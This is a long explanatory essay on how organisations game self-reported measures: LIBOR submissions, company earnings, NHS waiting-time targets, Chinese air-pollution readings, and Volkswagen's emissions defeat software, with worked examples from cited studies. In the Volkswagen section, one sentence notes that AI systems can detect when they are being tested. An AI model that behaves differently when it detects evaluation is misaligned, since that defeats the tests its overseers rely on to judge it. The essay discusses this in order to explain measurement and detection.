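The banks behind LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, supplied the figures themselves, whereas a hotel has to impersonate customers to fake its online reviews. Each working day, a panel of large banks stated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks in various currencies and for various periods. Lenders used the averages to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and other contracts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) puts the value of products affected by LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, at hundreds of trillions of dollars.

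For LIBOR, a bank had to state the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount just before 11 a.m. if it sought and accepted offers from other banks, according to the question quoted by Mondaq. A bank that had taken no such loan that morning had to estimate. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the answer was a matter of opinion, and a bank typically chose from a range of rates, any of which could be a true answer.

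### One bank among sixteen

The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarter of submissions and averaged the rest, to limit the influence of odd ones. Suppose 16 banks honestly submit 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%. The administrator drops the top four and the bottom four, and the other eight average 3.075%.

| Who changes their submission | Published rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.07500% | |
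| The bank at 3.10% submits 3.06% | 3.07000% | −0.00500 |
| The bank at 3.10% submits 2.95% | 3.06625% | −0.00875 |
| The four highest banks all submit 2.95% | 3.03500% | −0.04000 |

In the third row, the administrator discards the false 2.95% but still publishes a lower rate, because the bank's 3.10% is no longer in the middle group and another bank's 3.03%, previously too low to count, has replaced it. A submission of 1% would have had the same effect, so trimming limits one bank's influence but does not eliminate it. Trimming works less well against banks that cooperate.

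Even changes this small could be worth a lot because so much money depended on LIBOR. A trader who owed three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would save $125,000 from the change in the second row and about $219,000 from the change in the third.

### Profit and reputation

Banks had two motives for misstating their borrowing costs. The first was to benefit their traders, who held derivatives, contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR. Traders asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates for a figure that suited them. They wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, so the errors could largely cancel out over a year.

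The other motive became important in the financial crisis of 2008. A bank that reported having to pay more to borrow than its rivals was admitting that other banks thought it might fail, so every weak bank had a reason to submit a low figure. Trimming did not discourage this, because each bank's submission was published under its own name even when the administrator left it out of the average.

British and American authorities found both kinds of conduct at Barclays and fined it about £290 million in June 2012. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion that December. The UK's Financial Services Authority counted 257 requests by Barclays traders for particular LIBOR or EURIBOR submissions between January 2005 and June 2009, about one every four or five working days. This count doesn't show how often Barclays gamed its submissions, because several requests could concern the same day, submitters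 could ignore them, and requests made across a desk left no record.

### Why the convictions fell

In 2015, Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, received a 14-year sentence for conspiracy to defraud, reduced to 11 years on appeal. Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR. The Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025.

Hayes had admitted asking for rates that would help his trading, but said he wanted only rates within the honest range, like the 3.06% in the second row of the table. The trial judge told the jury that if a bank had given any thought to commercial advantage, its submission could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was an error, because whether a submission reflected the submitter's real opinion was a question of fact for the jury. The judge's direction had stopped the jury from considering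 Hayes's defence. The judge in Palombo's trial had made the same basic error in a milder form.

The court saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. But the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which had prosecuted Hayes and Palombo, will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

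The Court of Appeal then quashed the convictions of five more people, all former Barclays employees, on 7 October 2026 (Associated Press, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026). Two days later it overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). Courts have now overturned eight of the nine convictions from the SFO's investigation.

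Choosing 3.06% over 3.10% because a colleague will profit is gaming in the sense used here, even if both are honest answers. The choice makes LIBOR no better as a measure of what banks pay to borrow. Someone who sees only the 3.06% can't tell why the bank chose it, which is the main reason nobody has a good estimate of how often banks gamed LIBOR.

### Rates built on real loans

LexisNexis notes that LIBOR had fallen out of use by 2024. Its main successors, SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars, come from records of actual overnight loans. SOFR is a median weighted by loan size, so half of the money lent that day earned this rate or less and half earned this rate or more.

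To move such a rate, a bank has to borrow or lend real money at a bad price. Suppose overnight loans total $1,000 billion, with $450 billion at 4.29% or less, $300 billion at 4.30%, and $250 billion at 4.31% or more, so the median is 4.30%. To raise the median to 4.31%, a bank must borrow more than $500 billion extra at that rate. Overpaying by 0.01 percentage points on $500 billion for one night costs about $139,000.

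The bank would also gain much less than it could have by moving LIBOR. A three-month contract now typically uses all the daily rates in the period, so moving one day's rate hardly changes the total. On a $10 billion contract, the bank in this example would gain about $2,800. It would need a contract of more than $500 billion to profit.

Two firms could lend to each other at a false price and cancel out the cost, but they would still need enormous sums, and both would have records of the loans. Manipulation would be cheaper on a quiet day or in a smaller market. But banks no longer have the reputational motive, because they don't have to announce what they think they would pay to borrow.

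### The kink at zero profit

Companies also report their own results. Annual profit, or earnings, depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills, so a finance chief can often turn a small loss into a small profit without inventing a sale. Researchers can measure gaming better in company accounts than in LIBOR because they have thousands of companies to compare and several independent ways to detect it.

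Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that American companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Yearly changes in earnings followed the same pattern, with unusually few small falls and unusually many small rises. Researchers call this break at zero a kink or discontinuity, and it is a case of bunching.

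Their test compares the number of companies in each narrow band of earnings with the average for the bands on either side. It is good at detecting a kink in the distribution but bad at measuring the kink's size. In this invented example, 100 companies turn a small loss into a small profit.

| Band | Honest accounts | Reported accounts | Average of neighbouring bands, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
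| Larger loss | 380 | 380 | |
| Small loss | 400 | 300 | 450 |
| Small profit | 420 | 520 | 370 |
| Larger profit | 440 | 440 | |

Only 100 companies moved, but the test shows 150 small losses missing because the surplus of small profits in the neighbouring group raises the expected number of small losses. Burgstahler and Dichev's result is therefore strong evidence of a kink in the distribution, but it doesn't measure the share of companies that gamed their accounts.

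A kink could also appear without any gaming. Profitable companies pay tax, which pulls their earnings towards zero, while one-off write-offs push loss-making companies further below it. But Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) point out that the kink is stronger where companies have more to gain from reaching zero or can reach it more easily.

The kink's later disappearance also counts against an innocent explanation. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a board to oversee auditors and made companies report on their internal controls. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the kink vanished soon afterwards and had not returned. Companies still paid tax and wrote off assets after 2002, so taxes and write-offs can hardly have been the whole cause.

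The kink survived in quarterly accounts, which auditors do not have to check, according to *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025). A kink also remained at the profit that stock analysts had forecast, in both annual and quarterly accounts. The stricter rules therefore probably reduced gaming in audited accounts, but some managers may have switched from trying to stay above zero to trying to meet forecasts.

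### Asking finance chiefs

Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, surveyed chief financial officers (CFOs) by email. To make honesty easier, they asked what percentage of other companies, in any given year, use the discretion that accounting rules allow to misrepresent their performance. The question excluded fraud. The average answer was 18.4% among the 169 respondents from public companies and 30.4% among those from private companies. Respondents thought that such a company typically misstated its earnings per share by about 10%.

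The 18.4% figure is an average of guesses that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Only 5.4% of those invited replied. Finance chiefs know how accounts are gamed, but they may know little about how often other companies do it.

They were better placed to describe motives and methods. Over 90% agreed that companies misrepresent earnings to influence the share price or because of pressure to hit targets, and 89% cited executives' pay. One interviewee described a quarter in which earnings could honestly come out anywhere from $1.45 to $1.55 a share, so managers discussed where in the range they wanted to be. This is much like choosing a LIBOR submission. Respondents also estimated that about 40% of companies that misrepresent earnings make them look lower, for example to save some profit for a worse year. Such companies would be hard to detect by looking at results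 around the zero line.

Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, asked executives about their own companies. Of those who answered directly, 26.8% admitted at least one kind of manipulation between 2018 and 2023. The most common kind, at 18.0%, was changing how the business was run to meet a short-term target at the expense of long-term value. 6.6% admitted manipulating accounting estimates, and nobody admitted fraud.

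Other executives took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Gies College of Business' *Gies researcher uses novel approach to uncover prevalence of earnings manipulation* (2025) explains the method. Each person in one group reads a list of harmless statements, such as that they have children, and says only how many are true of them. Another group gets the same list plus a statement about accounting fraud. If the first group averages 2.000 true statements and the second 2.124, about 12.4% of the second group counted the fraud statement as true of them.

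The experiment estimated fraud at 12.4% of companies over the whole period, but the method is imprecise because ordinary differences in the harmless answers can hide the effect of the confessions. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error would be about eight percentage points. The response rate of 12.9% was high for this kind of research, but guilty executives may have been less willing to reply, even anonymously.

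### Inferring the frauds that nobody caught

Dyck and colleagues based their estimate on the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients rather than on asking people about fraud. They compared 353 of those clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted existing frauds that came to light between December 2001 and the end of 2003.

Let f be the share of companies that commit fraud and c the share of frauds that someone catches, with A for Andersen's former clients and N for the others. The researchers can observe only the products of the two, so they divide one product by the other:

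(c_N × f_N) / (c_A × f_A)

They then assume that both groups were equally dishonest, so f_N and f_A cancel out, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, so c_A is 1. This leaves c_N, the normal catch rate. The shares in this table follow from the published totals and ratios.

| Measure of misconduct | Exposed at former Andersen clients | Exposed at other companies | Implied catch rate |
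|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 2.0% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 14.4% | 4.9% | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47% |
| Enforcement by the SEC | 3.7% | 1.9% | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues pooled the first two rows to get their best estimate of the catch rate, 33%. A new auditor is likely to find false accounts but has little chance of finding other kinds of securities fraud. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, was sued for not telling shareholders that its revenues depended on illegal price fixing.

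In an average year from 1998 to early 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 33%, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, detected or not. This estimated rate varied over the business cycle, from 15% in 2000–2001 to 7% in 2004–2005.

Dyck and colleagues got the 10% by applying a catch rate for accounting offences to a broader class of fraud. Using that class's own catch rate, 47%, would give 7%. They consider 47% too high because the extra scrutiny probably missed many frauds unrelated to accounting. That is plausible, but the data can't show how many it missed.

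### Were Andersen's clients worse?

The main objection is that Andersen may have attracted or tolerated dishonest clients. If its clients were 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the catch rate would be 50% instead of 33%, and the share of companies committing fraud would fall from 10% to 7%. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's clients, however, the true share would be nearly 13%. Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, but that holds only if Andersen's clients and other companies were equally dishonest.

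Dyck and colleagues tested this on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Slightly more of them had to correct their accounts (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could be due to chance. A lax auditor might leave more frauds undiscovered, so counts of known frauds aren't enough on their own. But two of the measures were scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts, whether or not anyone has caught it, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on these. An earlier study had found more manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but Dyck and colleagues found no difference when they compared similar companies in Texas.

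They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. Former Andersen clients were no more likely than other companies to have to correct their accounts or face SEC enforcement. For securities fraud the ratio was 0.63, so former Andersen clients were still caught about 1.6 times as often. With only 53 cases, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the result does not rule out a real difference between the groups.

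The small number of cases is a problem for the main estimate too. The 29% in the first row of the table rests on seven frauds at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. If there had been five frauds at former Andersen clients instead of seven, it would have been 41%. The estimate in the second row is much steadier because it rests on 168 cases, but some of those corrections may reflect a new auditor's different judgement rather than earlier dishonesty, which would make the catch rate look too low.

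The list experiment provides a rough outside check on the 10% estimate, though it covers a later period and includes smaller companies. In Dyck and colleagues' data, securities frauds lasted just under two years on average. If 10% of companies are committing fraud in any year and each fraud lasts two years, about 5% start one each year. Over five years, around 30% of companies would commit fraud at some point, if none did so twice. Cade and colleagues found 12.4%. Fraud may have become rarer after Sarbanes-Oxley, and their statement about accounting fraud would not cover a case like Sotheby's. Guilty executives may also have kept quiet, or the 10% estimate may have been too high.

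## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

Long queues had been the best-known weakness of England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) for decades. From 2000 the government set maximum waits for planned operations and lowered them in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Emergency departments also had to treat, admit or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival, and the required share was 98% when that target came fully into force in December 2004. Nobody regularly audited the waiting times that hospitals reported in the 2000s.

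Ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. This target applied throughout the UK, but only England made it part of a public ranking (Bevan and Hamblin, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, 2009). From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, zero to three stars a year, based on a few key targets and a longer list of other measures. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs, and trusts that did well got more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet economic planning.

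Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients stayed longer than four hours, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of category A calls on time. By the end of 2002–03, when the target first counted towards their star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

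### Altered times and cancelled appointments

An official inspection cited by Bevan and Hood found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, probably made up of calls that had actually taken between eight and nine. Faster driving is unlikely to explain the spike, because a crew can do little about the last minute of a journey.

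Changing the recorded times of calls that narrowly missed the limit could hardly have raised a service from 40% to 70%, so much of the improvement must have had other causes. One may have been the choice of which calls to count, as the share of emergency calls logged as category A ranged from under 10% in some trusts to over 50% in others. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would get help to many people sooner but delay it for those in remote places.

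Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency departments' performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

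Patients also remembered longer visits than hospitals recorded. In 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said their visit had been that short. Patients may misjudge the time, or count from when they walked in rather than when a clerk registered them. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients reported some improvement too.

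The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists for planned operations, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

In the worst documented case of harm, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients are known to have lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this neglect of untargeted work.

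Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of organisations in the studies they reviewed gamed their targets. The low figure matches the three trusts out of 41 that deliberately misreported their lists, and the high figure is the third of ambulance trusts with corrected response times. Counting every trust with a reporting error, rather than only those three, would give 46%. These are shares of organisations, so they don't measure how many patients' records were false. Bevan and Hood say they cannot give an accurate overall rate because evidence of gaming mostly came to light by chance, and they suggest ministers may have preferred not to look for it.

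Their paper concludes only that nobody knew how much of the improvements was real. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan answered no, arguing that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### England and Scotland

England and Scotland had much the same health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed responsibility for the Scottish health service to a new administration in Edinburgh. Scotland kept a maximum wait of 12 months but did not publish each hospital's results or threaten managers' jobs. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime:

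effect = (change in England) − (change in Scotland)

Between the late 1990s and 2000–2004, the share of waiting patients who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England, depending on the data used. The share who had waited more than a year fell by only 2 to 3 points more on the more cautious data, but this was a cut of about 60% because such waits were rarer to begin with.

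The estimates vary because Scotland's published figures left out many people, including patients who had turned down or missed an admission date or whose treatment had low clinical priority. In December 2002 about 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published total was about 79,000. By March 2004 the published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than nine months. With the missing patients added back, the share was over 10%, so Scotland's figures also understated long waits, even though its health service had weak sanctions.

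In a second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked at how long treated patients had waited. England's average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland's, and its wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days. The paper's coefficients imply that most of the 13 days came from longer waits in Scotland, where the average rose by about eight days, while England's fell by only four or five. Attributing the full 13 days to the targets therefore assumes that English waits would also have lengthened without them. Propper and colleagues think they would have, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a path similar to Scotland's.

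They also looked for the side effects critics had predicted. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment and did not admit fewer emergency patients. Waits did not cluster just below the limit, probably because the limit fell every year. A patient left waiting for 14 months under a 15-month limit would soon exceed the next one.

Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%, and deaths after a heart attack also fell. Many other things affect death rates in the two countries, so this is poor evidence that the targets saved lives, but it is evidence against widespread fatal harm. Within England, hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not have higher death rates either. Death rates do not measure non-fatal harm, such as patients going blind.

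### Patients removed from the list

Propper and colleagues found signs that hospitals manipulated waiting lists. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. Compared with a hospital under little pressure (at the 10th percentile), one under heavy pressure (at the 90th) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter. It also removed about 180 more from its list without treating them and suspended about 70 more. Time spent suspended did not count towards the target.

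About 15% of the people who left English waiting lists each quarter did so by removal. Some of these removals were proper because the person had died, recovered or had their operation elsewhere. The quarterly totals would look the same whether a hospital corrected its records by phoning everyone on its list and removing 180 such people, or gamed the target by removing 180 people who still needed surgery.

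Propper and colleagues concluded that the extra removals were probably either good housekeeping or too few to affect patients overall. They acknowledge that their health measures covered only patients whom hospitals treated, so anyone wrongly removed would be missing. Following removed patients for a year or two would help to check this. If many were referred again for the same complaint, or arrived as emergencies, the hospital had probably removed people who still needed care.

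The maximum wait for planned care fell to 18 weeks in 2008. The present Labour government has promised to meet that standard again by 2029, and a commentator at Health Policy Insight expects "targets and terror" to return with it. That would again give hospitals a reason to remove patients from waiting lists or suspend them.

### The four-hour target and deaths

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested the effects of the four-hour target with data from all 155 English hospital trusts. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. This result and the individual cases in Bevan and Hood's paper can both be accurate, because a practice at a few hospitals, or one that affects a few patients in each, can be too small to detect in national data.

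Records of individual patients can reveal smaller effects. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the required share had fallen to 95%. A hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average visit. The distribution of visit lengths had a very large spike just before four hours.

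As in the bus example, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to cases well away from the cutoff, here visits shorter than three hours or longer than about six hours and 40 minutes. In the published version (2023), the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range. In a 2019 version by Gruber and colleagues, the average reduction was 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

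Measuring the effect on deaths is harder, because people who stay longer in an emergency department tend to be sicker. When the target moves some of them to just under four hours, the death rate there changes even if nobody's treatment does. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this new mix of patients should have had:

expected rate = ρ × d₁ + (1 − ρ) × d₂

Here ρ is the share of patients who would have left within four hours anyway, d₁ is their death rate without the target, and d₂ is the same rate for patients whom the target moved forward. In an invented example, if ρ is 70%, d₁ is 2.5% and d₂ is 3.5%, the expected death rate without the target is 2.8%. An actual rate of 2.4% would mean that the target prevented four deaths per 1,000 patients.

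The real estimate was about that size. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than expected. After a year, the reduction was about 3%.

The calculation assumes that how ill long-stay patients were did not affect which ones staff hurried. If staff hurried the healthier ones, d₂ would be too high and the target would appear to save lives when it did not. In the invented example, the whole benefit would disappear if the hurried patients' true death rate were 2.2% instead of 3.5%. Gruber and colleagues checked whether hurried patients differed in age, sex or arrival by ambulance, and found only a slight excess of women. That is reassuring, but doctors could have used other information about how ill patients were when deciding whom to hurry.

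The pattern across illnesses also suggests that the effect is real. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and diseases of the blood vessels, for whom an hour's delay can matter. Patients with several kinds of cancer showed no benefit.

The same study found that hospitals admitted 4.6 more of every 100 affected patients to a ward than they would have without the target, an increase of 12%. These admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or nights in hospital, so most were probably gaming, meant to end the patient's recorded wait within the target time. They still raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The extra admissions do not seem to explain the lower death rate, which varied with the reduction in patients' waiting times but not with the increase in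 admissions.

### What a spike at four hours can mean

The spike was still there more than two years after NHS England began testing replacements for the target. HSJ's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es* reported that many hospitals, including some of the best performers, still dealt with large numbers of patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Staff can produce such a spike in several ways. The table illustrates them with a patient who would otherwise have stayed for 4 hours 40 minutes but whose record shows 3 hours 55.

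| What staff did | Effect on patients | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tests and treatment sooner | Shorter wait | Times of tests and treatment |
| Moved the patient to a ward to stop the clock | Same wait for treatment, in a bed | Time of first treatment on the ward |
| Left the patient in the ambulance for 45 minutes | Same wait, and one ambulance fewer on the road | The ambulance's own arrival time |
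| Wrote down a false time | None | Automatic timestamps, or a patient survey |
| Treated the patient ahead of a new arrival | Shorter wait for one, longer for the other | Waits and health of the other patients |

Only the first is clearly improvement. The last could be either, depending on which patient was sicker.

Gruber and colleagues' data rule out false times as the whole explanation. Admissions and deaths both differed from the expected rates. They should have matched if clerks had merely rewritten a random selection of late times, because that would have changed the mix of patients but not anyone's care. Hospitals that narrowly missed the target also paid fines they could have avoided with a few more false entries. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed it by less than two percentage points.

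The data also show some queue-jumping. When a department had more patients close to the four-hour limit, new arrivals who were likely to need a long visit waited longer, but those with quicker problems were not delayed in the same way.

The practice of holding patients in ambulances outside is harder to rule out. The study measured waits from the hospital's recorded arrival time, so if staff registered patients only when they came through the door, its figures would leave out any time spent waiting outside.

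## Air-pollution readings in China and car emissions tests

Chinese city governments collected the readings of dust in their own air, and carmakers knew exactly what the official exhaust test would involve. Both therefore had opportunities to game the results, although instrument readings seem harder to misreport than English hospital waiting times, which depended on when staff started and stopped the clock.

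### Blue-sky days

From 2000, China's major cities had to publish a daily air pollution index that ran from 0 to 500. Any day at 100 or below was officially a "blue-sky day". The index reflected whichever of three pollutants was worst that day, usually PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). The PM10 limit for a blue-sky day was an average of 150 micrograms per cubic metre.

The central government graded cities partly on their blue-sky days, and good grades could help local officials win promotion. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010, in which p is the share of blue-sky days in the year:

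points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

A city got no points if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, and the full 20 points at 85%. In between, each extra blue-sky day added about 0.1 points. Cutting PM10 from 250 to 160 on a given day earned a city nothing, but changing a reading from 151 to 149 earned full credit for that day. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, also describes a "model city" award that required 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007.

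Officials could report a false number or use a loophole. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of readings, so a city could blame faulty equipment and discard up to 12 hours of readings. Suppose PM10 averages 130 for half the day and 190 for the other half. The full-day average is 160, but if the city discards the dirtier half, the average is 130 and the day counts as blue.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily air-pollution data for 2001 to 2010 and looked for a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cutoff. They used PM10 concentrations rather than the index because converting concentrations to index values can itself create breaks. For sulphur dioxide, the conversion formula alone would put about three times as many days just above 100 as just below it.

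In the main test, 61 of 111 cities (55%) had a suspicious break at the PM10 limit. Chance would produce about six. The count varies somewhat with the test's settings, and Ghanem and Zhang summarise it as about half of cities. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing had the break, but Shanghai did not. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, showed no such pattern.

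Some cities closed factories or restricted driving to reach their targets, which does clean the air. These measures could produce extra days below the limit, but probably not a sharp break in the readings there, because no city can control its air precisely enough to get 149 rather than 151. Ghanem and Zhang still call their evidence only suggestive, because they had no independent readings to compare with the official ones. They also compared similar cities in similar weather, and found that suspicious readings were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. Pollution lingers when there is little wind, and good visibility makes a falsely low reading easier to believe.

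The 55% is a share of cities over ten years, and the share of days falsified was much smaller. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye?*, estimated that cities had falsified 3.1% of their blue-sky days, or about 8.5 days a year in the average city. Under the grading formula, that many days were worth less than one point out of 20.

Cities falsified pollution readings on about 2.4 more days a year when their party secretary, the most powerful local official, had attended an elite university. Ghanem and colleagues suggest that these officials had more to gain because their prospects of promotion were better. That fits the cost-benefit condition, though the evidence is only a correlation.

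### Readings sent straight to the central government

Both estimates cover only falsification near the cutoff, so they would miss a city that lowered every reading. Evidence on this wider under-reporting came when China automated its monitoring. Like central marking in New York, automation took scoring away from the people being judged.

Under the old system, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside checks. The new system sent readings to the central government in real time, published them hourly, and set off an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. The government ordered 74 cities to switch by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, so better equipment can't explain a change in the readings.

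*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examined 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre as soon as a city switched to automated monitoring, which was 35% of the average reading after the switch.

Many cities switched in midwinter, when China's air is dirtiest, so the researchers adjusted for season and weather. They also checked satellite measurements of haze, which local officials could not alter, and found no jump. Monitors at American diplomatic missions in five cities showed no significant jump either.

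Because the timetable was staggered, the researchers could compare cities that switched in January 2013 with nearby cities that had not yet switched. They found that reported PM10 rose by roughly 24% to 32% and stayed higher through the year. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for their deadline, where officials were less likely to have chosen a convenient date to hide the change. Sulphur dioxide readings did not change significantly, and nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%. PM10 readings did not bunch at the thresholds after the switch.

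Of the 74 cities with fairly complete data, 33 (45%) had a statistically significant jump. This is close to Ghanem and Zhang's share, but they found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. Both could be right, because Ghanem and Zhang's test measures how certain a break is, not how much pollution a city hid. Perhaps rich cities lowered only the readings near the cutoff, while poor ones lowered readings at all levels.

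The size of the jump suggests that much of the falsification involved readings far from the cutoff. If a city lowered 3% of its readings by 10 micrograms each, its average would fall by only 0.3 micrograms. But the studies cover different years, so cities may also have falsified more by 2012 than before. Using satellite and weather data, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that PM10 before the switch was 29% higher than cities had reported.

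Residents had been using those figures to make decisions. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. The new system came with more publicity about pollution, so more accurate readings may explain only part of these increases.

Real-time reporting protects a reading after it is taken, but people can still tamper with the air that reaches the instrument. In Xi'an, police arrested five environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Caixin also described consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions data for companies. Other officials reportedly sprayed water in front of monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues think this was less common than misreporting had been. Blocking one detector is riskier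 than changing a number in an office, because the reading may no longer match those from nearby stations.

### Volkswagen

Carmakers can't usually send regulators a false reading, because the official test takes place in a laboratory under set rules. But the test can be easy to recognise, because the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers, and its wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves.

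Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected when they were being tested for emissions. During a test, the car ran its exhaust treatment fully and met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, the software cut back the treatment, and the car emitted many times the limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. American regulators followed up, and in September 2015 they publicly accused Volkswagen of cheating. The company admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

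The road measurements worked because the software could not detect that the car was being tested. More laboratory tests would not have helped, since the software would have recognised them all. The same problem arises with AI systems that detect when they are being tested.

Eleven million is the number of vehicles that one company's decision affected. It doesn't show what share of carmakers cheated.

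### The legal gap in fuel consumption

Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides. Official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) also differed from those in real driving, but the methods manufacturers used to achieve this were largely legal. The old European test gave them a lot of freedom. For example, they could start it with a fully charged battery, so the engine had less work to do.

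Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, estimate that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. A gap can arise without gaming, since people may drive faster than the test assumes or use the air conditioning. But drivers' habits would have had to change enormously to explain a ninefold increase in the gap.

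The timing also points to gaming. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption ratings with fuel records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. Before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on the ratings, the gap between the two was small and fairly stable. It grew quickly as EU standards and national taxes began to reward low ratings, and averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. They conclude that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policies began were false. Their data can't separate tricks during the test from engine designs that save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

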